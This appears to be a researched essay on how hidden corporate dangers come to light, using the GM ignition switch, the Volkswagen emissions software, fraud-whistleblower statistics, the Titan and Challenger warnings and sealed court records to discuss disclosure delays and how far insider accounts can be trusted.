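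An outsider worked out what was wrong while investigating the death of Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse whose 2005 Cobalt lost power in Georgia in March 2010. According to ABA Journal's *Solo practitioner 'single-handedly set the stage' for massive GM recall*, her family's lawyer, Lance Cooper, first became suspicious because the car's data recorder showed that the whole car had lost power, not just the steering, and because GM's notices to dealers suggested that drivers could switch off a moving car by accident.

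The family hired Mark Hood, an engineer in Florida. In autumn 2012 he photographed, X-rayed and dismantled the switch but could not explain the failure, according to Deadline Detroit's *How a Florida engineer found a fatal flaw in Chevy Cobalt*. Then he bought a replacement from a GM dealer for $30 and saw that its plunger was different.

On 29 April 2013, Cooper questioned DeGiorgio under oath and showed him X-rays of the two switches. DeGiorgio still denied knowing of any change, but the next day he took apart two switches himself and saw the difference. By July, GM's own expert had confirmed Hood's finding, and in August the company settled with the Meltons for $5 million. In late October, the supplier sent GM the records proving that DeGiorgio had ordered the change.

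By the test used here, the physical change was not insider-only information, because anyone could have found it by comparing the switch from an old Cobalt with a $30 replacement. But outsiders had no reason to compare two parts with the same number until a crash made them suspicious. They also could not learn from the parts who had ordered the change, or that GM had known the first switch failed its specification. Cooper needed GM's employees and files to establish those facts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that he obtained more than 32,000 pages from GM and questioned about a dozen of its engineers.

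### Knowledge scattered through the company

After the recall began in February 2014, GM's board asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. Jennings and Trautman quote his best-known conclusion: "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility."

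Valukas's findings and the facts GM admitted show that different employees knew different parts of the problem. DeGiorgio knew from 2002 that the switch was too weak. Some employees had understood by 2001 that turning the key out of "Run" would disable the airbags. But Valukas (2014) told senators in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that the engineers who investigated the stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not realise this. They treated the problem as an inconvenience, debated whether repairs were worth the money, and rejected an improved key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

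From 2007 another engineer tracked Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had failed and noticed that many of the cars had recorded the key in "Accessory" or "Off". GM's lawyers learned of the same crashes through lawsuits. By early 2011 some of the lawyers knew that several cases involved an "anomaly" in the switch, but nobody at GM had yet traced it to the weak plunger.

The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager objected in 2004 and 2005. He thought GM should fix the switch regardless of cost, because a driver could suddenly lose power steering and brakes. If he had gone to NHTSA, he could have told it about the specification, the failed repairs and his own dissent. But he was not thinking of the airbags either, so he would have warned NHTSA about stalling, which newspapers were already describing.

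No single insider could have disclosed the whole danger at that stage, much as different offices at Boeing and the FAA each knew part of the truth about MCAS. Protecting whistleblowers does not solve this problem, because they can report only what they know or can find.

It also helps a company to say that knowledge was scattered, because this makes a failure look like confusion instead of concealment. Insurance Journal (2014) noted that Valukas was chairman of a law firm that served as GM's outside counsel. He later represented GM in its agreement with prosecutors. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him that his report "amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges". The group accused him of omitting documents in which senior managers treated stalling as a safety defect, and of ignoring reports of deaths and injuries that GM had handled from 2004.

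Outsiders can check part of Valukas's account. GM gave plaintiffs the documents that his report cites, but a judge let the company withhold the interview notes, according to Courthouse News. The report is therefore more reliable on what employees wrote than on what they told him they had understood. GM's later admissions support the main sequence of events, although the company negotiated the statement containing them.

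### When the pieces came together

In spring 2012, GM engineers were looking for an electrical fault at a scrapyard when one of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They measured the force with a scale for weighing fish, which a colleague bought at a bait and tackle shop. An electrical engineer in the group then found the old customer complaints and the 2005 bulletin. The next day he told his boss that the weak switch was probably the reason the airbags failed, and the boss told a senior safety manager and a company lawyer. Measurements with better equipment confirmed the weakness in May, so confusion cannot explain the last 20 months before the recall.

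From then on, several people at GM could have warned the regulator that drivers were in danger, even though they did not yet know about the 2006 part change. In July a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. They answered that the engineers were still working on a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

At GM, only a committee of three vice presidents could decide that a safety defect existed, and no employee had authority to report one to NHTSA without that decision. Managers kept the ignition switch problem outside the normal recall process while they looked for a full explanation and an affordable repair. A slide from the recall discussions, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), listed 23 claims of failed front airbags and priced key inserts at $14.2 million and new switches at $37.7 million.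 The committee did not approve a recall until 31 January 2014.

Prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect starting in spring 2012, ten years after DeGiorgio approved the switch. They needed evidence of deception because Congress had set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline. In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the company kept to the terms. Knowledge of the defect had been divided within GM, which delayed the recall for years and also shortened the period the charges covered.

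## What outsiders found by themselves, and how often insiders are the source

Mark Hood compared an old GM ignition switch with a $30 replacement and found the change that had confused the company's investigators for years. He was looking because a woman had died, whereas the outsiders who exposed Volkswagen's diesel cars had no crash, lawsuit or tip to start from.

### The road tests

Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, pollutants that contribute to smog. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use diesels sold in the United States to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, not to catch anyone, according to CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University that ran the tests. The centre proposed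 a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

In the official American test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and hills. They checked each car for fault codes beforehand and found none. They also ran the official test on two of the cars at the California regulator's laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

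| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in hills |

Car A therefore emitted at least 30 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Poor equipment is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers compared their portable instruments with the laboratory's. They also ran the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the limit, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed.

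None of this proved that anyone had cheated. Other researchers had already shown that one common type of emissions control works poorly in slow traffic. Thompson and colleagues suggested that some of car A's excess emissions occurred while it was cleaning its soot filter, a process that could interfere with the device that traps nitrogen oxides. They warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars, and they did not name the manufacturers. In September 2015, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst performers as Volkswagens.

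### From the effect to the cause

Volkswagen took advantage of this uncertainty. When Californian and federal regulators followed up the road tests with questions and their own tests, the company blamed innocent technical faults, according to the charges described in The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016). It then recalled cars for a supposed repair that did not fix the cause. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the researchers submitted their report, Volkswagen engineers admitted to the California regulator that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that turned the pollution controls on when it detected the official test and off in ordinary driving.

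James Liang, who worked in Volkswagen's diesel development department, later pleaded guilty. According to the Justice Department, he admitted that he and others began designing the engine in about 2006 and created the software when they realised they could not meet the American limits. The disclosure lag, from the start of the design work to the engineers' earlier admission, was therefore about nine years. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* gives the number of cars sold in the US as about 590,000.

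In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues located the code by analysing the software that runs the engine. One of them, Kirill Levchenko, said in a UC San Diego news release that laboratory testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore". By the test used here, the software was not strictly insider-only information, because every affected car carried a copy. But Contag and colleagues already knew there was something to find, which someone searching the code in 2010 would not have known.

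Outsiders could not have learned from the code what people at Volkswagen had said about it. Autocar, summarising the company's agreement with prosecutors, reports that engineers objected to the software in 2006 and again in 2007, and that managers overruled them. One manager told those present, in effect, "not to get caught". Some insiders therefore knew of the deception and objected to it about seven years before the road tests, but outsiders' measurements prompted the regulators' detailed questions.

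Measurements alone could not have distinguished Volkswagen from its competitors. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and emissions averaged more than six times that limit, according to University of Michigan LSA. The other carmakers did not hide the software that reduced their pollution controls, but claimed it fell under legal exemptions, some of which are valid. To tell a hidden cheat from an openly claimed exemption, regulators needed to know what the software was for and what the company had told them about it.

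Better tests can narrow this gap. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) describes how outside testers can look systematically for suspicious emissions controls without seeing a manufacturer's files, but they can only infer the intention behind what they find.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Volkswagen is only one case, and it is famous because the outsiders succeeded. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) provides a broader count. It examined alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. These cases involved misleading investors, for instance with false accounts, rather than safety failures.

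The three economists started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits. They kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. After two further filters they had 216 cases. Almost all ended in settlements without an admission of wrongdoing, so "fraud" here means a serious allegation. For each case they read about 800 news articles to work out who had first revealed the alleged fraud.

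In 64 of the 216 cases it was the company's own management or board, usually after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. The other 152 divide as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| News media | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
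| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

Employees exposed more of these frauds than any other group, but their share was one in six. The insiders' share depends on who counts as an insider. Auditors fit the definition used here, because they work for the company under contract and see its private books. Including them raises the insiders' share to 28%. Adding the 64 cases that management or the board revealed brings the insiders' total to 106 of all 216 cases, or about half.

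The figure for employees may also be too low. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the scandal, so for the energy company Enron they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the Enron whistleblower. They credited journalists only when an article did not attribute its information to anyone else, but they could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off the reporter. The figure for short sellers is partly inferred too. The news coverage pointed to short sellers in only five cases, and the economists added 17 in which bets against the company had risen sharply beforehand.

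Law firms exposed only 3% of the frauds, while litigation supplied the documents for 350 of the 361 health studies in the review by Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues. These figures are compatible because the first counts who exposed a fraud and the second counts where documents came from. Lawyers rarely raise the first suspicion, because they need a reason to sue. Once they have one, they can use discovery to get records that nobody else could.

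The 17% is not a reliable estimate for safety information. A listed company must publish audited accounts, so anyone who suspects fraud has somewhere to start, and a short seller can make a lot of money by being right. Facebook did not have to publish anything comparable about teenagers' well-being. But outsiders can measure a car's exhaust directly, while they cannot inspect a company's bank transfers. Insiders could matter more or less for safety than for fraud, depending on the product.

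### What rewards change

Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the rest. The percentages imply about 7 of 17 healthcare cases and 19 of 135 others, so the difference, though statistically significant, depends on a small number of people.

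Healthcare employees might also feel a stronger moral duty to speak, or their companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more staff see what executives do. The effect remained when the economists allowed for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management it had. Rewards did not seem to attract weak claims, since a smaller proportion of suits ended in dismissal or a small settlement in healthcare than elsewhere.

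Whistleblowers received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million in three settled cases. But 82% of the employees who gave their names said that as a result they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

Job protection did not visibly increase the share of frauds exposed by employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report accounting problems, but their share of exposed frauds fell from 18% before the Act to 13% after it, while the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. The later period was short and several rules changed at once, so these figures do not prove that protection is useless. But they suggest that keeping a current job is a small benefit to employees if the rest of the industry will no longer hire them.

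This kind of reward may be harder to use for safety. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. But a dangerous product may injure people without costing the government anything it can recover, and an employee who warns early enough may prevent the loss. A safety reward would therefore need another source of money, such as fines for hiding a risk.

### The secrets missing from every list

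Dyck and colleagues point out that they could not observe frauds that nobody caught or that companies stopped before the public heard of them. Any list of famous corporate secrets has the same gap. Beri and Baker acknowledge it for their 30 whistleblowers, all of whom got their information out.

A list of known cases can understate how much insiders matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose companies hold 200 dangerous secrets. Outsiders could discover 100 of them by testing products or studying public records, and only insiders know the other 100. Outsiders expose 60 of the first group, and insiders disclose 20 of the second. Insiders are then the source of only a quarter of the 80 known cases. But the 20 secrets they disclosed would not have come out without them, and the other 80 that only insiders know are still hidden.

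A count of past disclosures can therefore show which routes have worked, but not how much remains unknown or how much would have stayed unknown if insiders had kept quiet.

### Using Arthur Andersen to estimate what stays hidden

To estimate the missing part, researchers need a group of companies that suddenly came under close examination for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen created such a group. Andersen had audited about one-fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing a similar scandal. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for one.

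Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared former Andersen clients with other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so executives could not have adjusted their behaviour in advance.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with round numbers. Imagine 1,000 former Andersen clients and 1,000 other companies. Investigators find fraud at 30 of the former clients and 10 of the others. If both groups were equally dishonest, and if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients, then the other companies also had 30 frauds. They were caught in 10 of them, so the normal rate of detection is:

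(10 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (30 ÷ 1,000) = 1/3

If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower. Suppose the former clients had 45 frauds and investigators found only 30. The other companies would also have had 45, and the 10 detected there would be 22% of them. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe their estimate of hidden fraud as a minimum.

But that holds only if the two groups were already equally dishonest. If the other companies had just 15 frauds, investigators caught two-thirds of them and the hidden share is much smaller. Dyck and colleagues tested this assumption with eight measures of misconduct, or of signs of it, from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

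The real sample contained 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The strictest measure covered only 21 frauds, all of which auditors had helped to expose. The published detection rate of 29% implies that about 7 were at former Andersen clients and 14 at the others. With so few cases, the estimate is fragile. Two fewer frauds at former Andersen clients would have raised it to 41%. A second measure, based on 168 corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical errors, gave a similar rate of 34%.

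Combining these two measures, Dyck and colleagues put the detection rate at one-third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Two other measures gave higher rates, which they think are probably overestimates. The measure covering all securities fraud gave 47%, but it includes failures to disclose facts outside the accounts, and the extra scrutiny is unlikely to have exposed all of these. Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission gave 52%, but these depend on the agency's willingness to act, and it had little incentive to bring a case against a defunct firm like Andersen. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an earlier draft of the same paper, put the rate at one quarter.

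In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that was later discovered. Dividing that figure by the detection rate of one-third gives an estimate that about 10% were committing such fraud, whether or not it was discovered.

The extra cases among Andersen's former clients could make hidden fraud look more common than it was. After Enron, nervous auditors may have demanded corrections that they would have considered unnecessary a few years earlier, so some of these cases may have involved borderline accounting rather than serious misconduct.

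Neither the one-third figure nor the 17% can be applied to safety secrets. But the one-third figure comes from a field where every listed company must pay an auditor to check its books each year, and where investors can profit from exposing a lie. No outside auditor was checking Facebook's unpublished research or Merck's internal analysis of deaths in the same way. There is little reason to assume that the public eventually hears about most hidden dangers.

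### When outsiders can find a danger themselves

Outsiders do best when they can obtain a product and use it as they like. The West Virginia researchers could drive a Volkswagen up a mountain, and Consumer Reports could send protein powder to a laboratory. Outsiders had no practical way to obtain a 737 MAX and feed it false sensor readings. They can pay to use an AI model that its developer has released, but not one that the developer uses only internally.

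Even when outsiders can obtain the product, they need to test it in conditions that its maker did not anticipate. Volkswagen's cars passed the official emissions test every time because their software detected it. The researchers found the excess emissions by driving the cars normally, and they did not need to know that the software existed.

A danger may also leave public traces, such as the undeployed airbags in the Wisconsin Cobalt. Vioxx left a much fainter trace, because a heart attack in someone taking the drug looked like any other heart attack. Only people who could compare large groups of patients could see the excess, and for the Alzheimer's trials those people worked at Merck.

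Finally, someone needs a reason to look for a hazard. Without one, it can be neglected even when the data are public, as happened for several years with the risk that showed up in the pooled Vioxx trials. The Volkswagen project went ahead because the ICCT hoped to prove that diesel cars could be clean. Money was hardly an obstacle to such work, since the project cost about as much as a few new cars and led to $4.3 billion in penalties.

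## How long disclosure takes and what sets it off

The road tests that exposed Volkswagen were cheap, but nobody ran them until the company had been selling the cars for years. Disclosure lag is the time between the earliest company record showing that someone knew of a risk and the date the information reached a regulator, a court or the public. The date of the first outside signal helps to explain the lag. This is when people outside the company first had evidence of a danger, even if they did not know the cause.

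The table adds two cases to those already described, both disasters that insiders had warned about. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch, killing seven astronauts, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. In June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing five people.

| Information | First documented internal knowledge | First outside signal | Disclosure | Lag |
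|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco lawyer's memo calling nicotine addictive | July 1963 | 1953, tumours in mice | May 1994 | Nearly 31 years |
| GM's weak ignition switch | 2001 | By June 2005, stalling | February 2014 | 12 to 13 years |
| Volkswagen's test-detecting software | About 2006 | May 2014, road tests | September 2015 | About 9 years |
| Slow pilot response to MCAS | November 2012 | October 2018, first crash | October 2019 | 7 years |
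| Injuries and deaths in the Rock 'n Play | By 2012 | 2006, study of car seats | 2012 to the regulator, 2019 to the public | About 7 years to the public |
| Merck's full count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials | April 2001 | November 2000, VIGOR heart attacks | 2003 to the FDA, 2005 to the public | 2 to 4 years |
| Facebook's studies of teenagers | Autumn 2019 | By January 2020, a psychologist's warnings | September 2021 | 2 years |
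| Challenger O-ring memo | July 1985 | January 1986, the accident | February 1986 | 7 months |
| Faults in the first Titan | January 2018 | February 2018, alarm among specialists | February 2018, to a regulator | 19 days |

An average of these figures would mean little, because the cases are here for being famous.

### Which date starts the clock

GM's lag is 12 or 13 years if it starts with the supplier's failed tests in 2001. It is under two years if it starts in spring 2012, when an engineer told his boss that the weak switch was probably disabling the airbags. GM had the record from the start, but no one there understood it until 2012. Boeing's lag likewise falls from seven years to about three and a half if it starts with the 2016 redesign, which made a slow pilot response more dangerous.

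Measuring disclosure delay from an early start date can be unfair to a company, because investigators who know the outcome look for the first hint of it, and a large company's files also contain many warnings that came to nothing. But a late start date rewards a company for failing to connect what its employees knew.

The end date also depends on which disclosure is counted. The House committee revealed the slow pilot response at a hearing in October 2019 but did not publish the 2012 email about it until September 2020, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

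### Before or after the harm

The Challenger memo came out much faster than the tobacco memo, but by then the crew was dead. The most important question for the people at risk is whether disclosure comes before serious harm. Of the nine cases in the table, the Titan is the only one where it clearly did. Facebook is hard to classify because researchers still disagree about how much harm Instagram does. In the other seven, people had already died or, in Volkswagen's case, had breathed the extra pollution for years.

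This count probably understates how common early warnings are. When a warning prevents an accident, it also prevents the lawsuits and official inquiries that make a case famous, so the table can't show how often this happens.

### The Titan warning

David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, the American company that built the Titan. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), he submitted an inspection report on 18 January 2018 that listed 26 components needing correction or further attention. He wanted the company to deal with them before putting the vessel through its upcoming trials. At a two-hour meeting the next day, he argued for more tests of the carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate fired him four days later.

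On 6 February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, that OceanGate had retaliated against him for raising safety concerns. The agency therefore had his warning six days before the Titan's first dive with people on board, which went to three metres, and more than five years before the implosion.

OSHA had authority over the retaliation, but the Coast Guard was responsible for the vessel's design, as OSHA told ABC News (*OceanGate whistleblower says he had ‘no confidence’ in development of Titan sub*). On 26 February, an OSHA investigator emailed someone at the Coast Guard who no longer handled such cases. A forensic search after the accident found that the message never arrived. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself.

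In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him among other things of breaking a confidentiality agreement by giving information to OSHA. He withdrew his complaint in December, citing the emotional toll and the lack of progress. The US Coast Guard found that OSHA's investigator had a large backlog and never started investigating after both sides sent their evidence. OSHA says it opened an investigation, interviewed Lochridge and kept to the normal timetable.

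Lochridge testified that an investigation might have prevented the deaths (Fortune, 2024). The Coast Guard's investigators called the episode a missed opportunity and thought early intervention might have made OceanGate follow the rules or abandon its Titanic dives. But Lochridge had inspected a different hull from the one that imploded. A pilot found a large crack in the first hull in May 2019, and OceanGate later built another, also of carbon fibre. Lochridge's report could not have described flaws in the second hull, which did not yet exist, although his demand for proper testing applied to both.

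More than 20 submersible specialists outside the company also had doubts, and in 2018 they signed a letter urging OceanGate's chief executive to follow industry practice. They could judge the company's methods but not the condition of its hull. OceanGate told no customer or government agency about the crack, and blamed the cancellation of that summer's expedition on the loss of a support ship.

### How quickly whistleblowers act

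Lochridge is one of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker picked from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews and news reports, and recorded 58 facts.

At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half reported to an outsider first, and at least 83% eventually did. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it lasted a median of three years. The mean was about seven years, because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years.

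Organisations retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, depending on whether unclear cases are counted as retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). At least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% of the whistleblowers and helped those of 17% to 30%. Dyck and colleagues' figure for corporate fraud is higher, at 82%, but it also counts people whose duties had changed.

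Beri and Baker acknowledge that 30 cases is a small sample and that famous cases may be unusual. The sample also favours people who got their information out, and this bias matters most for timing. It leaves out employees who noticed a danger and said nothing for ten years, or never spoke at all, so the whistleblowers in it probably disclosed sooner than insiders generally do.

Even so, a first report came within a year, while the lag was seven or 13 years, which suggests that hesitation by the person who eventually speaks is a small part of the delay. At Boeing and GM, employees objected internally years before the public heard anything. Most of the delay came either before anyone understood the danger or after someone had reported it.

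### Where the time goes

An internal report has to pass through managers who each decide whether it is serious enough to send on. From December 1982, NASA classed the Challenger's O-rings as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, sent its vice president of engineering a memo warning of a "catastrophe of the highest order" (Letters of Note, *The result would be a catastrophe*, 2009). His boss stamped it "company private", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to investigators in February 1986, according to his account on the Online Ethics Center website.

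Warnings within NASA also failed to reach senior officials. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of damage to the O-rings, and that Lawrence Mulloy, its manager for the boosters, had waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 °F (12 °C), but their managers overruled them. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-rings, but the commission found no mention of the problem in the paperwork for that flight. It thought the launch would have been "highly unlikely" if the people in charge had known all the facts.

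Uncertainty slows disclosure because both sides can cite it as support. Thiokol's engineers saw the lack of flight data for such cold weather as a reason to wait, but without that data they also could not prove the seals would fail. Merck could likewise attribute the difference in heart attacks in VIGOR to a protective effect of naproxen until a placebo-controlled trial ruled that out.

Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. People who stayed silent may have been more afraid. Boisjoly left Thiokol after colleagues shunned him for giving the memo to the commission.

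Confidentiality agreements add the threat of a lawsuit or a financial loss, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until 2024. OceanGate sued Lochridge under such an agreement even though he had gone only to a government agency. The OSHA investigator considered the suit "a big red flag", but Washington state, where OceanGate was based, then had no law against suits meant to silence critics. The state's supreme court had struck down the previous law in 2015, and legislators did not replace it until 2021.

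### Sealed court records

Litigation produced most of the internal documents that health researchers have used, but it can keep documents secret for years. In a typical American case, a protective order bars both sides from sharing what they obtain in discovery. A document can become public if one side files it with the court to support an argument, since the law presumes that court records are open. The company then asks the judge to seal the filing. If the judge agrees and the case settles before trial, the public may never see the document.

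West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma in 2001 over its marketing of the opioid OxyContin. Levine and Girion (2019), in *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News*, told Congress that the judge sealed the evidence without explanation and unsealed it nearly 12 years after the case, following 2016 newspaper articles that described its contents. More than a dozen other judges had kept Purdue's records secret.

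The two reporters and their colleagues examined 115 of the largest groups of federal product-liability cases from the previous 20 years. In about half, judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety, and in 85% of those they gave no reason. The reporters had to infer what the sealed documents contained from unredacted passages and other filings. They claim that hundreds of thousands of people were killed or seriously injured after judges sealed such evidence, but this does not establish how many of those deaths and injuries disclosure would have prevented.

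A larger study, *Sealing Order Reform* (Engstrom, Engstrom and Gelbach, 2026), analysed more than 2 million federal civil cases and found the same habits. Judges granted about 90% of requests to seal, and nobody opposed about 75% of the requests. Many requests may be legitimate, such as those to protect medical records. But about half of the roughly 600 orders the researchers read closely cited no legal standard, so an outsider often cannot tell whether the judge weighed the public's interest.

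Few people in the courtroom have a reason to object to sealing safety information. The company wants to protect its reputation, the plaintiff's lawyer wants to avoid a costly side dispute, and the judge has other cases waiting. Even regulators usually can't see the sealed evidence. Reuters' *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators* found 55 large cases with sealed safety information, and only three had protective orders that expressly allowed the parties to share evidence with regulators.

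Court secrecy can add decades to the delay, as it did with the Remington 700 hunting rifle. Documents that a judge refused to seal in 2014 revealed that the company had known since the late 1940s about a trigger defect that could make the rifle misfire. According to Levine and Girion, judges had been sealing evidence of the defect since the early 1980s, or for about 30 of the more than 60 years between the company learning of it and the 2014 disclosure. People blamed the defect for nearly 200 deaths.

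Breaking such an order can be expensive. David Egilman, an expert witness in a lawsuit over Eli Lilly's antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, gave the company's records to *The New York Times* and paid Lilly $100,000 to settle the matter. About a year later Lilly pleaded guilty to illegal marketing and agreed to pay $1.4 billion. Egilman later saw Purdue's records as an expert in an opioid case. He asked a judge to release them but gave up when the judge seemed sceptical.

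### What ends the delay

Accidents are the most common trigger in the table. They give investigators a reason to demand records and injured people a reason to sue, but disclosure does not follow quickly. The GM recall came almost four years after Brooke Melton's death.

Leaving a company can also free people to speak, as it did Haugen, who no longer had a job at Facebook to lose. But most whistleblowers seem to report while still employed, as at least 77% of those in Beri and Baker's sample did. Béjar went public two years after leaving Instagram, and only after a subpoena.

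The prospect of a news story alone can prompt a company to act, as it did with the Rock 'n Play recall. Information can also come out by mistake. The reporters Levine and Girion learned what was in sealed evidence about Merck's baldness drug Propecia because lawyers had redacted their briefs badly.

### When the first accident cannot be undone

Late disclosure still helps when a product harms people one at a time. GM could replace the switches in cars that had not yet crashed, and Merck could stop selling Vioxx. But if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, a lawsuit might eventually reveal that the developer's tests had pointed to the risk, and withdrawing the model then would not stop the pathogen from spreading. For dangers like this, accidents and lawsuits would come too late to serve as a warning, even if they worked for cars and drugs.

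That leaves routes that can work without a victim, such as mandatory filing, inspection and whistleblowing. They help only if people can report a danger and act on it before it causes harm. Boisjoly wrote his memo six months before the accident, and the engineers made their final objections less than a day before it. Lochridge complained more than five years ahead, which was ample time, but to an agency with no power over the vessel. OSHA now sends such reports to a shared US Coast Guard inbox that a duty officer monitors, and Coast Guard investigators have recommended a formal agreement on what to do when a danger needs immediate action.

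The recipient must also be willing to act on incomplete evidence, because complete evidence may not be available until an accident happens. Doing so will sometimes delay a safe product. A regulator can limit the harm by examining a warning in confidence before deciding whether to alarm the public.

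## How far an insider's account can be trusted

A regulator that receives a warning in confidence still has to decide how much of it to believe. Four questions help with any disclosure:

- Did the person have direct access to the facts?
- Can others check the records?
- What did the person stand to gain or lose?
- Do independent sources agree?

An insider's job title is a poor guide to what information they could access. Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory and knew about the pressure there, but his warning did not mention MCAS. Frances Haugen's job at Facebook did not involve teenagers, but she could read the company's studies of them on its internal network. Of the 30 whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied, at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and at least a third were executives. The sample does not include people whose warnings had no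 effect, and they may have known less.

Whistleblowers' motives are usually mixed. Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in at least 87% of their cases, a grudge in at least 33% and a financial motive in 27%. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers were complicit, which gives a person first-hand knowledge but also a reason to shift the blame. A possible bias, such as Kronmal's paid work for people suing Merck, is a reason to check a claim rather than dismiss it. Someone who gives up a career to speak is probably sincere but can still be wrong.

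Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence if one could have learned from the other. Jeffrey Wigand testified that tobacco executives privately saw themselves as selling nicotine, which matches a 1963 memo by their company's lawyer. But the memo became public before Wigand testified, so the match supports his account less than it would have if he had testified first.

### Hard and soft information

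Economists' distinction between hard and soft information helps with the question about records. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, describe hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to pass on impersonally. Its content does not depend on who collected it. Soft information consists of opinions and impressions, and it loses much of its value when separated from the person who formed them. Jeremy Stein used the distinction to study large organisations such as banks. A loan officer who has met a borrower may be sure that the borrower is honest, but cannot prove it to head office.

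Documentary evidence is mostly hard information, while insider judgement, such as an AI researcher's unsupported warning about the next model, is soft. Stein's example of the loan officer also helps explain why warnings lose force as they move up a company. An engineer can't easily put unease into a form that a vice president three levels up can assess, but everyone who reads a measured reaction time of 10 seconds understands it the same way.

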